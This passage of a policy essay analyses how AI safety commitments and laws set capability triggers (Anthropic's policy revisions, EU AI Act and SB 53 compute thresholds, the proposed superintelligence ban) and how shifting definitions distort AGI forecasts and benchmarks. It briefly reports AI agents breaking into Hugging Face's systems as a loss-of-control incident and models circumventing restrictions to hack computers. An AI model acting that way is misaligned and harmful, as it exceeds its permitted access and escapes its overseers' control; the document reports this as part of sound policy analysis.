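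Habryka and Mowshowitz nevertheless think Anthropic was right to withdraw a promise it wasn't going to keep. They object to the idea that this settles the matter. Somebody who promises a friend a lift and then has to take a child to hospital is right not to turn up, but still owes the friend an explanation and perhaps a taxi fare. Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without a strong presumption against loosening. That would be fair for a research plan, but a promise is useful because it creates that presumption.

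### Five questions for a revision

An outsider usually can't see motives, but can often answer these questions:

1. Would the machine have met the old text? If it clearly would not, the revision has not yet excused anyone from anything.
2. Was the reason available earlier? A new reason suggests learning. An old one suggests time inconsistency, or a mistake that somebody should have caught.
3. Which way did the bar move? A change that costs its author something is hard to explain as evasion.
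4. Did the author apply the safeguards anyway? If so, the people who relied on the threshold have lost little, whatever the motive.
5. Who decided? If the author decided alone, outsiders have more reason to check the other four answers.

The table applies them to four cases from weapons, driving and AI.

| | UN weapons wording, "or" to "and", 2019–2026 | Tesla's city driving classed as Level 2, 2020 | Anthropic's self-replication trigger, 2024 | Anthropic's pause, 2026 |
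|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old text met? | Perhaps, by homing missiles | Disputed | No | No sign that a pause was due |
| Reason available earlier? | Yes | Yes | Mostly | In part |
| Direction | Covers fewer weapons | Fewer duties | Fewer duties | Fewer duties |
| Safeguards anyway? | Only the existing laws of war | No test reports to the state | Not at once | Current ones yes, future ones no |
| Who decided? | States, by consensus | Tesla, with the state able to object | Anthropic's board | Anthropic's board |

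In the weapons case, the states were bargaining over what a future treaty might cover. The revision didn't reflect learning, because nobody had discovered anything about homing missiles, which armies had used for decades, and the Harpy qualifies under either wording. It wasn't evasion either, because the states had not yet accepted any duty.

Tesla comes closest to evasion, although its label was probably accurate. The problem appears under the second question, because the cars needed a driver just as much when Tesla was advertising "Full Self-Driving", and the company relied on that need only where doing so reduced its duties.

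The change to the self-replication trigger is the one most likely to reflect learning, but the 2023 policy already said that a model at that level was unlikely to survive in the real world or get past simple security. Anthropic therefore apparently knew that the trigger might be too low. It activated ASL-3 safeguards seven months after the change, because of biological risk.

The withdrawn pause is harder to classify. The old text might not have required one even by November. The lower research threshold of 2025 required only ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case about misalignment. The higher thresholds were more likely to require a pause, and Karnofsky says the company's leaders thought they had a reasonable chance of reaching them within two years. Anthropic therefore changed the promise before it had to act on it and said so openly, which counts in its favour.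 Its answer to the second question would have been much better if the first policy had included an exception for competitors. METR published suggested wording for one a week after that policy came out.

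## Ways to write a trigger that does not rest on a disputed word

Many disputes over safety policies began when a model came close to a trigger and somebody had to interpret a phrase in it, such as "dramatic acceleration" or "expect". A trigger can instead depend on an amount of computing power, a list of traits, the calendar or an outsider's decision, and it can be divided into several small steps. Most of these designs are already in use, though all of them can still be disputed in some way.

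### Counting operations

Training a model takes a countable number of arithmetic operations. Developers plan that number before they start because it determines how many chips they need. They can therefore know in advance whether a law based on it will cover their model.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The developer may argue that the model isn't dangerous despite its size, so the threshold's main effect is to put the burden of proof on the developer.

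California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* gives the definitions and describes a second tier for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10²⁶. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered only models whose computing cost more than $100 million, plus cheaper models made by distillation (training a small model on a large one's outputs) if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The governor signed it that December on condition of amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and those amendments may have removed the cost tests.

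| Law | Line | What counts | Who can move the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | All training before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data | The Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | The original run plus fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | The legislature |
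| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | As amended, apparently the same as California | The legislature |

The counting rules can decide whether a model crosses a compute threshold. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations for the main run and 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is over California's threshold, although neither stage is over it alone. If the developer had instead used the 4 × 10²⁵ operations to generate training data with an older model, the EU would count them, but California's definition doesn't mention operations used that way.

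A cost threshold avoids counting operations but raises similar questions about which costs to include. According to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, Michigan's House Bill 4668 would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model.

### Claude below the line

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) quotes the remark that many used "considerably less" and reports a clarification on X that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

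That clarification matters because California counts reinforcement learning toward its threshold. Without the clarification, the models might have been over the threshold once someone counted the later training stages. Most of the year's Claude models now seem not to be "frontier models" under SB 53, even though the law's wording hasn't changed.

SB 53 probably still covers Anthropic, because a company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, even one model above the compute threshold. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to backslashN that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. But SB 53 requires a transparency report only for each new frontier model, so a company can be subject to the law while most of its products are exempt from that duty. (Anthropic publishes test reports for its models anyway.) Distillation could complicate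 this, because California's definition doesn't make clear whether a small model's total includes the operations used to train its teacher.

The EU's lower threshold probably still covers these models, since a model that used a fifth of 10²⁶ operations would be at twice that threshold. But if methods keep improving at the threefold yearly rate in Anthropic's example of normal progress, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three, which is below the EU threshold too.

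A fixed number has the opposite problem to definitional drift. A developer can't reinterpret 10²⁶, but the number gradually stops measuring what people cared about. Someone therefore has to be able to change it, which reopens the question of who. The EU gave the job to the Commission, which is supposed to take account of better algorithms and more efficient hardware. California considered letting its Attorney General adjust which developers SB 53 covers, but amendments removed that power, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The Department of Technology must instead send recommendations to the legislature every year, starting by January 1, 2027.

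The department has to consider whether developers can tell early and easily if the law applies to them, and whether outsiders can verify it. A threshold measured in operations lets developers tell early and easily, but it is harder for outsiders to verify. Until Kaplan's post, outsiders could only estimate how much computing power the models had used, and Nesov's guess for some of them had been about 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

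A more basic difficulty is that the department must keep the definition aimed at models "at the frontier", which is a relative standard. If the leading models use more computing power each year, the threshold should rise, but a threshold meant to track danger should fall because the same dangerous ability takes less computing power over time. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges in its findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

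One alternative is to measure what training achieved instead of how much computing power it used. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers would commit not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Better methods lower the loss even if computing power stays the same, so these limits would capture improvements that the 10²⁶ threshold misses. But as Kaplan notes, pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. A developer could use that stage to make a model much better at hacking without changing the loss.

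### Any one of six traits

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, and it has not become law. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" in many fields, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The word "match" makes the first part much easier to meet than the term "superintelligence" suggests, since most people would call a machine that only equals humans AGI.

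The bill also bars developers from building, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any "precursor" trait, meaning a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six such traits, the first of which is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Because any one trait triggers the ban, a developer gains little by disputing a single item. The word "or" widened the early definitions of autonomous weapons in Geneva in much the same way.

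Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that existing systems already have these traits, and cites the sponsors' press release as evidence. The release said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers", which is another of the six traits, and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The article grants that people could argue over whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but points out that "automate" has no such qualifier.

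The objection is right about the bill's text, but it matters less if the sponsors meant to cover today's models. They may well have, since the bill also pauses advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. In that case the bill works as intended and its title is misleading. If they meant to set a threshold for future systems, they set it at a point developers had already passed.

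Every capability threshold, including Anthropic's, is based on what a system could do instead of harm it has done, so Reason's complaint that the bill also bans systems on that basis applies to all of them. The article's point about penalties is stronger, because the bill would punish reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, and a developer facing prosecution needs to know what "could lead to" covers.

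The EU already uses a list in which no single item is decisive. The Commission can classify a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk after considering its size, training data, benchmark results and number of users, among other things. This protects harmless models that have one of the traits, but it gives the Commission a good deal of discretion.

### Reports by the calendar

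If a duty falls due on a set date, no one has to agree that a capability has arrived. Under SB 53, large frontier developers must send the state a summary every three months of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. In February 2026, Anthropic committed to publishing risk reports every three to six months, whether or not a model had crossed a threshold.

The advantage is that a company that thinks nothing has changed must still say so. Outsiders can notice if it says nothing, and they can compare its reasons with those in its previous report. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy, because acting too soon can entrench bad rules and waiting can leave people exposed.

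But a date-based trigger only requires a document, not a safeguard. With quarterly reports, a capability that arrives at a random time goes unreported for six weeks on average and three months at most, and the company can use the model internally throughout. SB 53 also lets the developer specify "another reasonable schedule", so even the date isn't fixed.

Laws usually also impose duties that apply after an event. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, while California's deadline depends on severity. Definitions cause problems for these duties too. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, California said the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law counts loss of control of a model as a critical incident only if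 it causes death or injury, which a break-in at a software company is unlikely to do. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state to strengthen it after the break-in (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### Letting someone else decide

The legislature dropped SB 53's original provision for independent audits from 2030. But in November 2026, a little over a year after the law passed, the governor released recommendations for independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and for a power to order emergency shutdowns (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, Governor of California, 2026). He had recently signed two laws that prepare for this. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

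To judge whether a threshold has been met, an outside body would need access to raw test results, records of computing power and the developer's unreleased models, since those may be the ones doing the research. It would also need to question staff without their managers choosing the questions, and to publish its verdict without permission. The developer shouldn't be able to replace it with a more lenient body, which is a real danger if verifiers compete for developers' business.

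METR had much of this access at Anthropic in the autumn but no authority to decide anything, and the redactions in its report prevented everyone else from checking its reasoning. A regulator with the same evidence and the power to act on it could enforce a decision without publishing trade secrets, though the public would have to trust the regulator. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it will go beyond one assessment and embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams, but that access would still be by invitation.

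A judge also needs a criterion to apply, and the expert panel in the Microsoft–OpenAI agreement never publicly had one. California's recommendations include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, described as AI designing "its own successor without human input". Read literally, this wouldn't cover a company where one person approves each design that the AI proposes. Ziosi and colleagues use the term for the full automation of AI research, while the Sanders bill would apply as soon as AI "greatly" accelerates that research. Even an honest, independent body could reach different answers depending on which of these three standards it used.

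### Several small steps

A single high threshold makes the whole commitment depend on one decision. In the earlier example, the developer would break its promise to pause, because it would lose 30 by pausing and only 8 by breaking its word. Suppose it had instead made four promises, due at successively higher levels of capability, and would lose 7.5 by keeping each one or 8 by breaking it. It would then keep all four, for a total loss of 30.

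This only works if people notice each breach. If breaking a small promise loses the developer only a quarter as much reputation, or 2, the developer will break all four, perhaps with less fuss than one large breach would have caused. Small steps therefore need outside checks more than a large one does. They are also easy to remove one at a time, as Anthropic's entry-level research threshold was. But the early steps do give a company practice, and they show whether the tests work while mistakes still do little harm.

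The EU sets duties for general-purpose models in two tiers. Providers of all such models have duties such as documentation, and the Commission uses 10²³ training operations as a rough guide to which models count. Heavier duties start at 10²⁵ operations.

| Design | Example | What people can still dispute | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | EU AI Act, SB 53 | Which operations count | Better methods carry the capability below the line |
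| List of traits | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (proposed) | Each trait | Covers existing systems, or nearly everything |
| Date | SB 53 summaries, Anthropic's risk reports | What the report must contain | Produces a report but no safeguard |
| Outside body | EU Commission's power to classify models | The body's criterion and access | Sees too little, or depends on the developer |
| Several steps | EU's two tiers | Each step | Someone removes the lower ones |

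### One index under four rules

The designs also take effect at different times, which an invented example can illustrate with numbers. A realistic index has a sizeable error. For example, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of about 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4.

Suppose a developer's best model scores 140 in the first quarter and gains 3 points every quarter. Each score has a standard error of 3 points. Everyone agrees that safeguards should be in place once true capability reaches 155. The developer's largest training run starts at 5 × 10²⁵ operations and grows 10 percent a quarter, and the rest of the progress comes from better methods.

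| Quarter | Score | Largest run (× 10²⁵) | Rule that takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 5.0 | |
| 2 | 143 | 5.5 | |
| 3 | 146 | 6.1 | |
| 4 | 149 | 6.7 | |
| 5 | 152 | 7.3 | Cannot rule out 155 |
| 6 | 155 | 8.1 | Fixed score of 155 |
| 7 | 158 | 8.9 | |
| 8 | 161 | 9.7 | Confirmed above 155 |
| 9 | 164 | 10.7 | More than 10²⁶ operations |

To be 95 percent sure that the model is below 155, the developer needs a margin of 1.645 standard errors, or 4.9 points. In the fourth quarter, the score of 149 plus this margin is 153.9, which is under 155. In the fifth quarter, the score of 152 plus the margin is 156.9, so the "cannot rule out" rule applies. A rule that requires 95 percent confidence that the model has crossed 155 doesn't apply until the eighth quarter, when the score minus 4.9 reaches 155.

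Suppose each quarter of needless safeguards causes 2 units of harm through delays and refused requests, and each quarter without needed safeguards causes an expected 10 units of harm. The index is equally likely to be consistently 3 points too low, exactly right or 3 points too high, so the safeguards are actually due in the fifth, sixth or seventh quarter, respectively.

| Rule | Cost if due in quarter 5 | Quarter 6 | Quarter 7 | Average |
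|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot rule out | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Fixed score | 10 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Confirmed | 30 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Computing power | 40 | 30 | 20 | 30 |

The fixed score does no harm if the index is right, but the cautious rule does less harm on average. In this example, that holds whenever triggering a quarter late does more than twice as much harm as triggering a quarter early. People would probably dispute that ratio most, since nobody has measured either harm. Raising the required confidence from 95 to 99 percent increases the margin to 7 points and makes the cautious rule take effect a quarter earlier.

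The computing limit does badly because most of the progress came from better methods. If the runs had grown by 30 percent a quarter with the same scores, they would have passed 10²⁶ in the fourth quarter, and the average cost would have been 4, the same as for the fixed score. So a computing limit can be reasonable as long as developers improve their models mainly by making training runs bigger, but Kaplan's figures suggest that they have had other ways to improve them.

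The example assumes that a point on the index means something. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, as the Celsius scale does. A fixed score can still serve as a threshold, since the index only has to rank models correctly near that score, but a threshold based on doubling the pace of progress can't, since it depends on comparing the sizes of gains. Using the doubling threshold also requires identifying what caused the speedup. By Epoch AI's index, progress sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models were on the rise, so a rule based only on pace would have come close to being triggered then as a sign of self-improving AI.

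## What shifting definitions do to forecasts

Someone who predicts "AGI by 2030" is predicting both when machines will be able to do certain things and which of those things people will then count as AGI. If people change the definition in the meantime, a forecaster who was right about when machines would gain those abilities can look wrong.

Suppose two forecasters track the same list of 1,000 office tasks. Both expect machines to be able to do 40 percent of them at the end of 2026 and another 10 percentage points each year. The first defines AGI as doing half the tasks and predicts it for the end of 2027. The second defines it as doing 90 percent and predicts it for the end of 2031. Their dates are four years apart because their definitions differ, even though they expect the same progress.

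Suppose progress goes exactly as they expected, but by 2027 most people have decided that half was never enough and that AGI means 90 percent. The first forecaster would be judged four years off despite having predicted every score correctly. Mistakes can also cancel out. A third forecaster, who requires 90 percent but expects gains of 20 points a year, would predict the middle of 2029. Machines would have reached only 65 percent by then, but if people had come to accept 65 percent as enough, the forecast would look exactly right.

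A forecaster who can't tell whether people will adopt the 50 or the 90 percent definition should put half the probability on 2027 and half on 2031. The average is 2029, but the forecaster doesn't expect either definition to be met for the first time that year.

### Tasks and occupations

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. They asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and the combined forecast gave this a 50 percent chance by 2047. They also asked when machines could do the same for every occupation, and the combined forecast gave that a 50 percent chance by 2116.

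An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every occupation too. It is hard to think of a view of the technology that would justify a gap of 69 years between the two. Grace and colleagues also found gaps of more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the 352 researchers surveyed in 2016 gave full automation of labour an even chance of arriving within 122 years.

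Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. People who got the occupations question had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made automating all of them seem harder. Some people may not have thought of physical work until they read the word "occupation". Others may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although both questions told them to consider only feasibility.

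The answer format also affected the forecasts. Half of the respondents were given years and estimated the chance of reaching a milestone by then, while the other half were given probabilities and named the years. For the tasks question, the 50 percent date was 34 years away in the first format and 17 years away in the second. That 17-year gap is larger than the 13 years by which the combined date moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT.

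Wording explains only some of the survey's errors. Researchers also seem to have underestimated how soon AI would solve long-standing mathematical problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems. They gave it a 50 percent chance of doing so within 27 years. By November 2026, three years later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, and Alpöge had used Claude to find the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem.

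### A panel that votes on the answer

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey of AI experts and of superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the answers from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

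- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, judged by how well people performed in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which both groups gave a median probability of 80 percent. Without that assumption the expert date is later. An overall chance of 50 percent is 62.5 percent of the 80, and the experts' conditional dates were 2050 for 50 percent and 2065 for 75 percent, so the unconditional date is somewhere around 2057. (This is rough, because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly.)

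Fixing human performance at its 2025 level was a good decision, because professionals who use AI would otherwise keep raising the standard that AI has to beat.

But the survey required panellists to forecast when more than half of them would agree that such a system existed, not when it would exist. If the panel becomes stricter, the date gets later even if the technology arrives on time, and the word "every" lets a strict panellist vote no over a single neglected occupation. A footnote in the post gives another definition, which requires more skill but less breadth, since AI must beat top human performance on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. Questions about what a panel will think are also easy to misreport. In a comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a reader thanks the institute for revising an earlier report after an error over a question framed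 this way.

Other forecasters give much earlier dates for a different milestone. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

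Part of the difference between 2027 and 2050, though probably not most of it, comes from the milestones, since one covers a single occupation and the other every desk job. Automated researchers could presumably work on automating the remaining jobs, so few people who expected the first milestone in 2027 would put the second as late as 2050. The panel also answered six months earlier, before METR published the estimate of Anthropic's pace that led Lifland and colleagues to shorten their forecasts.

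### Questions that outlived their tests

Forecasting websites try to avoid arguments over words by giving each question resolution criteria, the conditions for settling it. These criteria can affect a forecast more than the topic does. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten had estimates from "like 80% to 5%" for a question about AI songs in the charts, depending on whether a human composition with an AI singer would count.

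One of the best-known questions, on the site Metaculus, asks when someone will publicly announce the first general AI system. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* preserves a copy from March 2026, when about 1,800 people had made forecasts and the estimate was September 2032. A single system has to do four things:

1. Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose it.
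2. Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions.
3. Average at least 90 percent on a set of exam questions by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues.
4. Solve programming problems from a benchmark called APPS on the first attempt.

Models met the third criterion first, as OpenAI's o1 had already passed 90 percent on those exams in 2024. Longterm Wiki also summarises an analysis from the time of GPT-4o and o3, which placed models furthest from the mark in robotics and coding. The Turing test is harder to assess because somebody has to organise it. Jones and Bergen's games lasted five or fifteen minutes, and a company gains little from a two-hour version. The same is true of the model Ferrari. (The question now links to an archived copy of the assembly guides.)

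When a question joins its criteria with "and", it can't resolve positively until the last one is met. If each of the four criteria had an even chance of being met by 2030, and they were independent, the chance of all four being met would be 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. They aren't independent, so the true figure would be higher, but the estimate of 2032 may still depend heavily on people's views about the model-car criterion.

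Other questions depended on a test that disappeared. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) concerned an annual Turing test contest, and its five forecasters gave a median forecast of July 2031. The site eventually recorded the result as "Ambiguous". The contest seems to have stopped after 2019, which would explain that result. Another Metaculus question, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, attracted 791 forecasters and closed with an estimate of 60 percent. It was still unresolved in December 2024.

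On Manifold, a site where people mostly bet play money, users write the questions themselves. The user who wrote *Will we get AGI before 2026?* deleted their account, leaving nobody to decide what counted as AGI. In April 2025 someone proposed borrowing the criteria of another Manifold market, *AGI When?*, but those were "still in draft form" and referred to a Metaculus question or a bet between Kurzweil and Kapor. A moderator was considering two definitions, a very hard Turing test and an AI that could replace a remote worker. The moderator admitted to betting heavily against AGI in these markets, and leaned towards the Turing test because it seemed easier for AI to pass, so nobody could call the choice biased. This was honest, but a judge shouldn't have to choose a definition to avoid looking biased.

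A question with a named benchmark and a score did much better. Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024) asked about Chollet's first ARC puzzles. Its four forecasters gave a median of July 2026, and the site resolved it on December 20, 2024, the day OpenAI announced o3's results. The outcome still depended on how much computing power was allowed, because the model scored about 76 percent within the contest's computing budget and passed the 85 percent threshold, with about 88 percent, only when it used far more.

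The benchmark's name would also soon have become ambiguous. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reports the medium version's April 2025 result on the second set of puzzles, on which ordinary people averaged 60 percent. If o3 had arrived a few months later, forecasters could have disputed which set the question referred to.

### Two bets

In 2021 and 2022, the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano published odds on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano, who expected smoother progress, gave it 8 percent, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 percent. Manifold's market on the same event, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, would settle when either man acknowledged success.

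The phrase "by 2025" in the market's title was ambiguous because, taken literally, it could exclude the 2025 contest. Christiano said that contest counted, and on July 25, 2024, the title changed to "by the end of 2025". On the same day, Google DeepMind announced that its systems had scored one point short of gold. A year later, its Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold.

The terms stayed fixed, partly because outsiders set the exam and neither man controlled the medal threshold. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by August 2026, and the Olympiad was the only one it graded a hit. Its misses include the prediction that AI agents would "join the workforce" in 2025, which a more lenient grader might have passed because of a few pilot projects. Even a clean result is weak evidence of who forecasts better,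 though. Yudkowsky gave the event twice the probability that Christiano did, so someone who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one.

In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, bet a reader that within three years an image generator would correctly draw at least three of five odd scenes, given ten tries at each. That September he announced that he had won, using Google's Imagen. But he had asked for robots in place of the people in the scenes, and readers objected that details were wrong. Alexander agreed to wait. In 2025 a newer OpenAI model drew the scenes and his opponent conceded. The bet outlasted the early claim of victory because it had a fixed end date and an opponent who was still available to reject that claim.

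Kurzweil and Kapor's bet on the Turing test runs until 2029. Traders on Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* put the chance of a pass by then at 52 percent in late 2025. The market has a fallback in case Long Bets, the organisation that keeps the wager, no longer exists.

### Forecasting a number

METR's time horizon gives people a measured quantity to forecast in place of a word. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, has the model attempt the tasks, and fits a logistic curve that predicts success from task length. One way to write such a curve is

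*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* the human time, *h* the horizon and *b* how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is 50 percent. If *b* is 1, the model succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks a quarter as long, so a model with an eight-hour horizon is that reliable only up to two hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's figures for November 2026. Time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour, while public models in the 2026 figures reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

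People who forecast a number can quickly find out that they are wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the longest 80 percent horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos. The median expert also expected models to reach eight hours at 80 percent success by 2030. If these horizons double as fast as METR's main ones, models would reach eight hours around October 2026.

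METR's time horizons are also getting harder to measure, because METR is running out of tasks that are long enough. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most tasks behind the original figures took people eight hours or less, which is too short to test the leading models now. At the current rate, a 27-hour horizon would grow about tenfold in a year, to some 270 hours. METR would then need tasks that take a person around seven working weeks, and would have to pay skilled people to do them. It already skips some models for lack of capacity, and forecasts about time horizons can't be settled using models it hasn't measured.

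Human times are also uncertain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimated that correcting for noise in them might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30 percent, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60 percent. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), points out that METR had to guess the human time for tasks that no human completed. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, although it could still be wrong if METR's stronger testers did the harder tasks.

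An error by a factor of 2.3 equals 1.2 doublings, so it moves a forecast date by only a little over four months at the current rate. By contrast, the wording of the 2023 survey moved the date by 69 years.

Replacing the tasks causes a different difficulty, because a change of test can shift the meaning of a number as well as of a word. Early in 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR researcher, said it was no longer plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks by the end of the year. It also expressed doubt that METR could build software tasks quickly enough to measure the true horizon. In November, METR's figure for public models was 27 hours, not far from the 24-hour forecast that the researcher had given up. But the new tasks are harder, so that forecast may have been right, or METR may have measured something more demanding.

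The larger worry is that the horizon is still a proxy. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own internal work. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. If internal horizons also doubled every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 would mean a delay of about 18 months. Naam finds that OpenAI's grew much more slowly, which would make the delay longer and increasing. The exact ratios call for some caution because he used extrapolated horizons, not METR's direct measurements. Still, a forecast that treats "27 hours" as three days of an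 ordinary engineer's work predicts something METR didn't measure.

### Writing a question that someone can settle

Most of these failures were avoidable, and they suggest some rules for people who write forecasting questions:

- Ask about the same event in two wordings and publish both answers. Someone who saw only 2047 or only 2116 had no way of knowing how much the wording mattered.
- Ask what the machines will do separately from what a panel will call it. The 2026 survey combined the two.
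- Ask about each criterion on its own before joining them with "and", so that a neglected model Ferrari can't hold up everything else.
- Specify the version of the test and how much computing power and help the system may have. On the first ARC puzzles, computing power made the difference between 76 and 88 percent.
- Arrange for somebody to run the test, and say what happens if nobody does. The Loebner question needed a contest that no longer took place.
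- Name a judge with no stake in the answer, and a replacement in case the judge leaves, as the author of the Manifold market did.
- Give the last day that counts. "By 2025" needed a correction with a year to go.
- Settle in advance whether substitutions are allowed, or the first person to claim victory may do it with robots.
- If the test may need replacing, have several models take both the old and the new version, so that people can convert forecasts made on the old scale.
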